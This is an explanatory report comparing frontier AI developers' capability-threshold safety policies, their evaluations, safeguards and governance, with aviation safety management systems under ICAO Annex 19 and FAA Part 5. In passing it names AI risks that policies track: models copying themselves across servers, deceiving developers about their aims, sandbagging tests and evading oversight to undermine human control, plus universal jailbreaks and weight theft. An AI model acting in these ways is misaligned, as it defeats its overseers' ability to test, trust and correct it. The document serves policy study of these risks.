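# Capability thresholds and continuous safety management: frontier AI policies compared with aviation's safety management systems

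## What is being compared, and why?

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. A safety management system (SMS) is the formal, organisation-wide process that an airline, aircraft manufacturer or other aviation organisation uses to manage safety risk and check that its controls work. Most frontier safety policies are based on capability thresholds. The developer describes a level of ability that would be dangerous, tests its models for it, and promises stronger protection for any model that reaches that level. An SMS relies on routine work, in which staff look for things that might cause an accident and deal with them for as long as the organisation operates.

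AI developers have had such policies only since 2023 and keep revising them; by the end of 2025 Google DeepMind was on its third version. The aviation industry has had longer to learn what a safety process needs, and AI developers have looked to it from the start, but for its product testing rather than its SMSs. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, it likened the policy to the pre-market testing that car and aircraft makers carry out. Such testing aims to show that a product is safe before anyone buys it, whereas an SMS covers how a company works from day to day, both before and after a product goes on sale.

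### Frontier models and the harms in question

Sixteen companies agreed on a definition of frontier AI around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, defines it as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a chemistry paper and draft a letter. Because of this breadth, a developer that only meant to build a model that is good at science could also produce one that can advise on biological weapons. After building the model, the developer therefore has to find out what else it can do.

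*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, compares twelve policies. The three dangers that recur most often in them are that a model might help someone make a biological weapon, automate or strengthen cyberattacks, or do AI research at an expert's level and so speed up the development of even more capable models. Some developers also consider whether a model could copy itself across servers and earn enough money to keep itself running, manipulate people on a large scale, or deceive its developers about its aims.

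Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of harm severe enough to count. The model had to cause the harm directly, and the harm had to be one that would not have happened without it. Because of the second condition, testers have to compare how far someone gets with the model and how far they get with a library and a search engine, since a model that repeats what is already in a textbook adds little.

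A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do one of these things. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of threshold policies, described the ideal version in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Determined people with no relevant training would be given basic equipment and the model, and told to produce and release a particular weapon. Their results would be compared with those of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on a harmless pathogen. This is slow and expensive, and in 2024 most evaluations were instead sets of questions, in biology or chemistry for example, that should be easier than making and releasing a weapon. A model that fails these questions is probably little use to someone making a weapon, provided the testers tried hard to get its best performance.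 A model that passes may or may not be dangerous, and the developer has to decide how cautious to be without knowing which.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. Some safeguards limit harmful use. For example, a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, have other AI systems watch for such requests, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. Other safeguards guard against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because a thief may be able to undo the training to refuse.

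### Hazard, risk, control and near miss

Aviation has a more settled vocabulary for this kind of work. *Safety Management Systems*, the 2024 rule in which the US Federal Aviation Administration extended SMS duties to aircraft manufacturers, among others, defines a hazard as a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or incident. One of the agency's examples is a badly calibrated tool on an assembly line. A technician unknowingly finishes a job with it, and some time later an airline's pilots notice small, repeated problems with the flight controls.

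Safety risk combines how bad the outcome of a hazard could be with how likely it is, so two hazards with the same worst outcome can carry very different risks. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, defines it in *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) as the "predicted probability and severity" of a hazard's consequences. With the tool, the worst outcome might be the loss of an aircraft. How likely that is depends on how far off the tool was, how many aircraft went through the line, and whether the fault appears early and in a mild form.

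A risk control is anything that reduces a risk's severity or likelihood, as a safeguard does in AI. In this example, the manufacturer corrects how it calibrates tools, inspects them more often, and sends maintenance instructions to every operator that may be flying an affected aircraft.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an aircraft's controls might jam for a moment on approach, but the crew still lands safely. ICAO's nearest term is "incident", which it defines as an occurrence, other than an accident, that affects or could affect the safety of operation. Because the definition includes events that "could affect" safety, an airline can treat an event that hurt nobody as evidence.

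A model's ability to talk somebody through growing a pathogen is a capability, which in this sense is closer to a hazard than a risk. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what the safeguards stop, and what those users could do without it. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review backed by some 30 governments, AI developers' policies often do not explicitly connect capabilities to their effects in the world. Readers then have to look at a developer's chosen response, such as restricting access or delaying a release, to infer how much risk it will tolerate.

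### Where the two designs come from

The threshold design came from ARC Evals, which later became METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer state what level of ability it could handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would specify the limits, the protections, the tests that give early warning, and the response if protections fell behind, which might be a pause in development. It would also give outsiders some way to check compliance. The proposal had political appeal because its most burdensome requirements would apply only if the dangerous ability appeared. People who expected catastrophe soon and people who thought the worry premature could therefore support the same document. Karnofsky calls such promises if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, protections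 Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if they are not.

Anthropic published the first frontier AI policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by the middle of 2024, and at Seoul the sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu.ai and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, promised to do the same. They undertook to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. These policies and promises were voluntary. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine with capability thresholds and eight with conditions for halting development. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that reviewers concluded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened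 or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

Historically, according to the FAA, aviation safety work meant analysing past accidents and correcting their causes. This method can only work after an accident has happened, and it yields less as accidents become rare. A safety management system (SMS) aims to find hazards before they cause accidents. It does so through a safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance (checking controls against data) and safety promotion among staff.

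ICAO first put safety management provisions into its separate annexes on aircraft operations, air traffic services, aerodromes and other subjects. Two conferences, in 2006 and 2010, recommended a single annex, and the ICAO Council adopted it as Annex 19 in February 2013. In June 2025 the Council adopted a second amendment, applicable from 26 November 2026, which extends SMS to certified heliports and to operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. ICAO's standards apply to states, which either write them into national law or notify ICAO of any differences. In the United States, the FAA issued a rule in 2015 requiring airlines to have an SMS, and by 2018 it had accepted one from every airline under that rule. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX led to investigations of the FAA's oversight, Congress ordered the agency to extend the requirement to manufacturers, which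 it did in the 2024 rule.

The law requires an airline to have a safety management system (SMS), which a regulator inspects, while the first AI developers to write frontier AI policies did so voluntarily. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies in all four industries commonly define the acceptable level of risk and inspect more than once, whereas AI has relied mainly on companies governing themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described most AI risk management as still voluntary, but observed that a few jurisdictions had started to turn parts of it into legal requirements.

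The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Code's Safety and Security chapter commits developers of the most capable models to identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks throughout a model's lifecycle.

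### Three meanings of "continuous"

Safety management "throughout a model's lifecycle" sounds similar to what airlines do, but whether it is depends on what "continuous" means. The word can be used in three senses, and a process can be continuous in one sense without being continuous in the others.

The most obvious sense of "continuous" is repeated over time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a frontier model is safe enough, describes hazard identification as "an iterative and through-life process". Many frontier safety policies are already continuous to a degree in this sense. Nine of the twelve in METR's comparison include something on when or how often to run evaluations. The usual pattern is during training, before release and again afterwards, which leaves open how long the gaps may be.

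A process can also be continuous across an organisation. The FAA calls an SMS "organization-wide", meaning that pilots, mechanics and managers all contribute to the same system. Under the 2024 rule, an organisation that identifies a hazard must also notify others outside it who are in a position to address the hazard. The system can exclude payroll, customer payments and falls on the office stairs. For an AI developer, the equivalent would include the security staff, the engineers who use a model internally before its public release, and the executives who set release dates. A developer could test every model weekly without involving all these people.

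The hardest demand is openness to hazards that nobody listed beforehand. In another of the FAA's examples, an airline's pilots begin to find landings at one airport more difficult. They tell their managers, who notice that several such reports have come in, assess the problem and notify the airport. No test was due, and nobody needed to have identified that airport as a danger beforehand. A capability threshold, by contrast, begins with a list of abilities to test for. A developer that reruns the same three tests each month is continuous in time but not open to unlisted hazards.

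*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) measures developers' policies against an ideal drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and banking, and says that a policy should provide for surfacing unknown risks. The argument is that some harms from frontier AI could be very large or irreversible, so developers may have little chance to learn by trial and error. The same argument limits what aviation can teach, since airlines learn a good deal from small problems that recur and do no lasting damage. It is also hard to say what AI developers should look for, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats the question of which hazardous events to identify in a frontier system as unsettled.

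Even aviation's open-ended approach to hazards has a limit. When drafting the 2024 rule, the FAA proposed replacing "foreseeably" in its definition of a hazard with the "potential to" cause an accident, as in ICAO's definition, but it ultimately kept "foreseeably". On a plain reading, an American airline must look for hazards that a careful person could have foreseen, which covers much more than any checklist but less than everything that might happen.

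### Four questions to ask of any risk process

Labels such as "threshold-based" and "continuous" hide a lot of variation. It is more useful to put the same plain questions to an airline's manual, a developer's policy or a regulator's code:

1. What starts an assessment? It could be a date in the calendar, a new model, a planned change, a certain amount of computing power spent on training, or a worried report from an employee.
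2. What does the organisation watch in between? It may collect data all the time, or it may know nothing new until the next test.
3. What must follow from a bad result? The answer can be anything from further study to a complete stop, and it matters who has the power to insist.
4. Who or what does the process cover? The answer might be one model, a product in customers' hands, a whole company, or its suppliers and neighbours as well.

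The FAA's example of pilots reporting difficult landings fully answers most of these questions. The pilots' reports start the assessment, the airline hears from them every working day, and the process covers both the airline and the airport. The answer to the third question is less complete, because the airline assesses the hazard and passes on a warning, but the example mentions no point at which it must stop flying there. Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment is more definite about the required response. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it, and must delay release if it can't do so. But the commitment by itself does not specify what anyone should watch between evaluations.

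## How does a capability threshold lead to action?

An if-then commitment can be stated in one sentence, but to act on it a developer has to work out how the harm would come about, which ability would make it possible, how to test for that ability, how early to react, which safeguards would be enough, and who decides whether work goes on. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, works through these questions for one danger, a model that could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He is not a neutral party, since he helped develop the idea of if-then commitments and discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

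### From a threat to a decision

The process begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it, and what the AI model would add. In Karnofsky's example, someone with the right training could already make certain weapons on a fairly modest budget, using materials that aren't especially hard to get. Few people have that training, and even fewer want to use it this way. But an expert might be able to coach a beginner remotely, using photos and video of the work, and if an AI model could coach as well as the expert, any determined user could get the same help. The danger also depends on whether suppliers restrict synthetic DNA and other key materials. If they did so tightly enough, even expert advice might not enable someone to make a working weapon.

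The threshold expresses this scenario as a level of model ability. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire and sets it at the point where the model's advice would give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests this might mean a more than 10 percent chance of success for a user with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Without figures like these, two testers with the same results could disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

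Testers then need something they can measure. Besides laboratory tasks and sets of questions, Karnofsky describes an experiment that uses no AI model. Some participants can message a human expert, who plays the part of a future model, and others cannot. The results don't show what any particular model can do, but researchers learn which steps beginners find hardest and when advice helps them most. They can also turn the conversations into quick automated tests. For example, a model might be given a photo of a participant's half-finished project and asked to diagnose the problem as the expert did. A model's score may understate its ability because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools, or overstate it because the model memorised similar problems in training.

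Most tests are easier than the real task, so a developer can use them as a safety margin by adding safeguards when the tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, rather than waiting for proof that it has crossed it. The margin also has to cover any capabilities the model gains after the test from better prompting or further training.

The example requires two safeguards. The developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting the dangerous advice, and it must store the weights where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. To test the first safeguard, a red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tries to extract the advice, and the protection counts as sufficient only if the team fails. A developer that can't provide both safeguards should not release the model, or even store it. Karnofsky accepts that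 in practice this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

### Why make the promise early?

One reason to make a promise conditional on a dangerous capability is that it requires little while the danger is still far off, so people who disagree about the timing can support the same promise. Karnofsky also thinks it helps with planning, because testers get a definite question to answer and the security team gets something like a deadline. If a company estimates how many years away the capability is, it can work out how many people it needs to hire now.

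These two reasons conflict slightly. Good security takes years to build, so a developer that plans properly starts spending on it well before any model is dangerous. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of protection in time. The promise is easy to make for a developer that is far behind the leaders, and harder for one that expects to reach the threshold soon.

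Karnofsky thinks the approach works best for risks where prevention is possible and important. Harms that build up through many small incidents may be easier to handle by noticing them and reacting. He also doubts that testers will ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely, and he expects that nobody has yet thought of some important risks. His partial answer is that a few safeguards, above all strong protection of the model weights, would help against many unforeseen dangers.

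### Anthropic's safety levels, up to version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, is the last to use the original design. It groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named loosely after the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Every Anthropic model had to meet at least ASL-2, which aimed to stop casual misuse and most opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to counter persistent misuse and skilled attackers without state backing. Four thresholds determined when a model needed more than ASL-2.

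| Threshold | What the model could do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 protections for both use and security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Probably ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
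| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risk from models with misaligned goals is acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

Before deciding whether to run its full set of tests on a model, Anthropic checked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a full assessment. A model met that standard if there had been either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in finetuning and in techniques for getting more out of a model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment at any time. Anthropic aimed to finish each full assessment within about a month.

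Effective compute has grown by a factor of *K* if a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with *K* times the training computation, whether the gain came from more chips or better algorithms. Anthropic used the same idea to define its AI R&D-5 threshold. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024 computing power grew 4.2 times a year, better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3, for a total of about 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, a factor of 35², which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. At the ordinary pace of 35 times a year, a fourfold rise takes ln 4 / ln 35 ≈ 0.39 years, or nearly five months, so the fourfold condition and the six-month condition would have tended to be met at about the same time.

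Anthropic doubled the time limit from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. In the same revision, it dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to justify a precise number.

Anthropic replaced the buffer with a burden of proof. To keep a model at ASL-2, it had to make a positive case that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. It had to map the likely routes to harm and show by testing that the model lacked the necessary skills. The testers had to use a version without safety training, since refusals could hide what the model could do, and forecast how much better it might do by the next round of tests. If Anthropic couldn't make the case, it had to act as though the model had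 crossed the threshold. Uncertainty alone was therefore enough to require ASL-3, which made the rule much stricter than one that applied only if the model had a given capability.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Before acting on it, they had to share it and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. If a model needed ASL-3 and the protections weren't ready, they could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending certain topics to a weaker model. If those weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps only rarely. The policy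 also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act.

Anthropic has since rebuilt its policy around periodic Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and puts the ASLs in an appendix.

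### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more selective about which dangers qualify. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. An area qualifies only if OpenAI can identify a plausible route to severe harm and measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be out of reach with older tools and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion, which an earlier version covered, failed these conditions, and OpenAI moved it to its ordinary usage rules. OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because no one can study them fully without access to classified information.

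Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, for example by giving beginners meaningfully more help in making known biological threats than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing such a model and protect it from theft during development. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, such a model could find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. In self-improvement, one test is whether AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

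At the Critical level OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must "halt further development" until "we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", with almost identical wording for cybersecurity. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume once it had described adequate safeguards, even if it hadn't built any. A separate rule mostly closes this gap by requiring Critical models to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while development continues. But in April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical standard. It had no Critical model either, and expected to update the framework before it had such a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, found the structure more sensible than before but the commitment weak, because the sections on safeguards set no level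 of assurance.

OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can order slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to prompt it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, with or without the group's participation, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, as long as OpenAI stays more protective than the rival and says publicly what it is doing.

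In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting it in August because its models were approaching or reaching Critical thresholds, and on 1 September it used the existing thresholds to rate a model called Astra as its first Critical one.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

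Google DeepMind sets its margin differently. The main thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of the framework was the newest on the company's list in July 2026, and the company was still using the levels that October, according to the contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To set a level, the company traces the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause it. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the most demanding research level when it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost.

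Google DeepMind runs what it calls early-warning evaluations before it first releases a new frontier model. It also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, at a point meant to flag any model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. This is a sensible way to choose the margin, because the right margin depends on how fast models are improving and how long the company waits between tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

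An alert requires the company's experts to estimate how close the model is to the critical level. They then draw up a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. But if they judge the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, the plan may be to update the alert threshold. Outsiders would need to see the evidence to judge whether the new threshold is well calibrated or wishful thinking.

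A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a governance body must accept it before release. This applies only to external releases when the danger is misuse, but also covers high-risk internal use when the danger comes from AI research. Google DeepMind also recommends a security level for each threshold, but it can accept a lower one if, for instance, its security already matches what others apply to similar models. In the passage of its first framework that Karnofsky quotes, the company said it would put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols, if safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.1 sets out conditions for accepting risk and leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies them.

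### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 protections

Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 shows how uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold can lead to substantial action. The threshold was CBRN-3, which concerns people with modest scientific training who want to make a weapon. Anthropic had concluded that ASL-2 was still enough for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had warned that models in the near future might need more. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company then began preparing ASL-3 for future models without waiting for one that needed it.

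When Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3. It publicly explained that it applied the ASL-3 protections anyway because of the trend since Sonnet 3.7 and the value of getting the protections to work before they became necessary. Anthropic had written in its policy that there might be a long period when a model was not demonstrably close to a threshold but the risk still could not be ruled out. It presented its choice as caution that the policy allowed, but the burden of proof in version 2.2 would have required the same protections for any model for which it could not rule out the need for them. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

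For users, the main change was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous material. Anthropic also added other monitoring and paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers. When someone finds one, the company can generate similar attacks and train a new classifier on them. Anthropic wanted to stop "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model to help reliably with a long series of weapons-related tasks. It did not try to stop people from learning the chemical formula for sarin, which is easy to find, and it accepted that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions.

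Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and company computers would run only approved software. The most unusual control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. To use invented numbers, copying one terabyte at ten megabytes a second would take more than a day. Anthropic described its actual limits as preliminary and expected to lower them.

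Anthropic also had to check whether ASL-3 was enough, and it ruled out a need for ASL-4. It might loosen or remove the new protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the CBRN-3 threshold.

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect eight days before the launch. Its one listed change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude threats from employees who had ongoing access to the weights or could request it, and from insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level didn't warrant protection against these groups. That may well be right, since a novice who wants a weapon is unlikely to have an agent inside Anthropic. Even so, the company changed the requirement just before it first had to meet it, and nobody outside had to approve the change.

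### What goes on between thresholds

All of these developers did some safety work whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. Below the first threshold, Anthropic trained its models to refuse harmful requests, ran automated detection of misuse, reviewed its suppliers' security and paid for reports of serious jailbreaks. Above it, the company had to state in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working, review their performance at reasonable intervals and reapprove them at least once a year. Its staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promised to rehearse emergencies such as a theft of model weights or a sudden pause in training, and to have outsiders review about once a year whether it had followed its procedures.

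OpenAI's framework also covers changes to models already in use. For example, if OpenAI lets customers finetune an existing model and its earlier reports no longer apply, it has to assess the model again. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has. Security staff are on call around the clock. However, version 2 of the framework replaced safety drills with what OpenAI called continuous red-teaming.

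Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Since April 2026, it has also had "tracked" levels for lesser but still significant harms. A model reaches one of these levels when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out its seriously undermining human control. Google DeepMind then makes periodic assessments, including of risky uses inside the company. It also draws on monitoring and incidents after release, and may revise a safety case in response.

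These policies can also expand to cover new dangers, although slowly. OpenAI keeps a research list that includes "sandbagging", when a model does worse on a test than it would in real conditions. Anthropic had a similar list with one entry, the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks. It promised to test for this ability and consult experts, and hoped to publish updates about every six months. But in version 2.2 of its policy, it had not decided what level of the ability would be too high, or what it would have to do if a model reached that level.

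## How does aviation's safety management cycle run?

In the United States, the FAA enforces the rules for a safety management system (SMS), which are in Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR Part 5). Part 5 describes a process that an airline must follow for as long as it is authorised to fly. It does not list dangers to test for.

ICAO's Annex 19, the international version, divides an SMS into the same four components as Part 5, and then into twelve smaller elements. Safety policy covers who is responsible and what the organisation is trying to achieve. In safety risk management, staff describe a system, look for hazards in it, and assess and control the risk. In safety assurance, they gather data to check whether the controls work and whether new hazards have appeared. Safety promotion means training and communication. Risk management and assurance form a loop, because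 staff who find a problem during assurance go back to risk management. Policy and promotion provide the people, money and knowledge to keep the loop going.

### Policy and promotion

Part 5 requires one "accountable executive" to sign the safety policy and take ultimate responsibility for safety. This person must have the final say over the operation and control its budget and staff, so a company can't give the job to a junior safety officer. ICAO similarly distinguishes responsibilities, which managers may delegate, from accountability, which they may not. The executive appoints managers to coordinate the safety management system, help find hazards and monitor risk controls. The company must also state which levels of management may accept a risk, so that a supervisor trying to get a late flight away doesn't make a director's decision.

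The safety policy must include safety objectives, a commitment to provide resources, rules for reporting hazards, a definition of unacceptable behaviour and an emergency plan. Since 2024 it has also had to include a code of ethics that makes safety the organisation's highest priority. Congress required the code for manufacturers, and the FAA extended it to every organisation covered by Part 5.

For safety promotion, the company trains people for their part in the SMS and tells them about hazards that affect their work. It must also explain why it took a safety action or changed a procedure. A mechanic who knows the reason for an extra inspection is less likely to skip it and more likely to notice if the reason no longer applies.

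The organisation needed for all this depends on the size of the company. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the rule that first required airlines to have an SMS, counted 90 airlines in January 2012. A third of them had ten or fewer aircraft, and a tenth had more than 270. At the large airlines that tried out SMS before the rule, each division typically had a safety committee under a senior manager, with a working group below it to handle daily business and a company-wide committee above it. At a small airline, the director of safety might be the only support staff, and managers could form a committee when needed.

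### What starts an assessment

An organisation must apply safety risk management on four occasions:

1. It introduces a new system.
2. It revises an existing system.
3. It develops an operational procedure.
4. It discovers, through safety assurance, a hazard or a control that isn't working.

An SMS therefore has its own triggers for assessing risk, and airlines don't reassess every risk every day. An airline assesses planned systems and procedures before introducing them. A finding from safety assurance can also trigger an assessment at any time and on any subject, including one nobody had considered before.

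"System" here includes people, procedures and buildings as well as machines, so a new route or a different way of inspecting an engine can count as a change to it. But Part 5 gives no minimum size for a revision, and a manager who considers a change too small to matter won't start an assessment. The organisation must also monitor its surroundings for changes, including unplanned ones, which gives some protection against this. ICAO requires a process for identifying any change that may affect safety risk, though it places this under assurance rather than risk management.

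### From a hazard to a control

In this invented example, an airline plans to start eight flights a day to an airport in a mountain valley. The route is new and the pilots need a new approach procedure, so the airline has to apply risk management before the first flight.

Its staff begin with a system analysis, which must cover the purpose of the route, the environment in which the aircraft will fly, the procedures that crews and dispatchers will follow, and the people, equipment and facilities that the route needs. It must also cover interfaces, the points where the airline depends on another organisation, such as the airport or air traffic control. Interfaces deserve separate attention because each organisation may assume that the other is dealing with a problem. The 2025 amendment to Annex 19 explicitly includes them in hazard identification.

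The staff use this analysis to look for hazards. They learn from weather records and local pilots that strong gusts blow through the valley in the late afternoon. A gust could leave an aircraft too fast or too high shortly before landing, which pilots call an unstable approach. If the crew continues, the aircraft might land hard or run off the end of the runway.

The airline then has to analyse the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Part 5 sets no figure for acceptable risk, but requires each company to define a process for making that judgement. This suits a rule that covers both large airlines and small air-tour operators, but it means the regulation doesn't specify how much risk a particular airline will accept.

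Here the airline decides that the risk is too high without further controls. It proposes simulator training for every pilot on the route and a wind limit above which crews must divert to another airport. Before putting these controls in place, it has to evaluate whether they would make the risk acceptable. The evaluation could also reveal side effects, such as aircraft needing more fuel if they divert more often. If the proposed controls aren't enough, the airline has to find better ones or give up the route. Part 5 doesn't specify when it must give up the route, so the decision depends on the airline's own definition of acceptable risk.

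While studying the airport, the staff also notice that its wind sensor stands in a sheltered spot and probably reads low. The airline can't move the sensor, but it has to tell the airport. It must notify any organisation that contributes to the safety of its services and that could, as far as it knows, deal with the hazard. Organisations under Part 5 must investigate any such notices they receive. If the airline found that one of its aircraft types handled badly in gusts, it would have to notify the manufacturer, and a manufacturer with its own SMS would have to investigate.

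The airline must keep a record of the assessment for as long as the controls remain relevant. If someone proposes dropping the wind limit in ten years, the reasons for the limit should still be on file.

### Checking whether the controls work

Once the flights begin, Part 5 lists the minimum the airline must do to track how they are going. The airline must monitor its operations and the environment around them, audit its processes, and evaluate the SMS itself. It must investigate incidents and accidents, reports that someone may have broken a regulation or ignored a control, and hazard notices from outside the airline. It must also have a confidential system for employees to report hazards and suggest solutions without fear of reprisal.

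Confidential reports can include things that no instrument records, such as a pilot's feeling that crews are hurrying their checks on one route. But people will stop reporting if they expect to be punished. Annex 19 therefore requires countries to keep safety data out of disciplinary or criminal proceedings against employees. An authority may lift this protection if the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. It may also do so if releasing the data is necessary for justice or safety and the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future reporting.

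Every six months, Part 5 also requires companies that both design and build an aircraft to send the FAA a summary of the confidential reports they have received, so the regulator learns something about employees' concerns even if nothing has gone wrong. This is the only fixed interval that Part 5 sets for monitoring. An airline's accountable executive must review safety performance "regularly", but Part 5 does not define the word, so a complacent company could leave long gaps between reviews. The FAA can ask at any time for the data that show a company has a proper SMS.

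In each review, the company compares its performance with its safety objectives. It checks whether staff are complying with the controls, whether the controls and the SMS are effective, and whether there are new hazards or changes that might bring them. If pilots on the valley route have been missing their simulator training, the training may still be a good control, and the airline can correct the problem by getting them to attend. If they have all attended and the training hasn't helped, the control is ineffective and the airline has to go back to system analysis, as it does when a review finds a new hazard.

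### Safety indicators

A large airline collects far more data than its executives can read, so it summarises some of the data in safety performance indicators. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) defines these as metrics for measuring and monitoring safety performance, including progress towards an objective. The main guidance on choosing and using indicators is the fourth edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018). ICAO planned a fifth edition for the end of 2025, but its website still presents the fourth.

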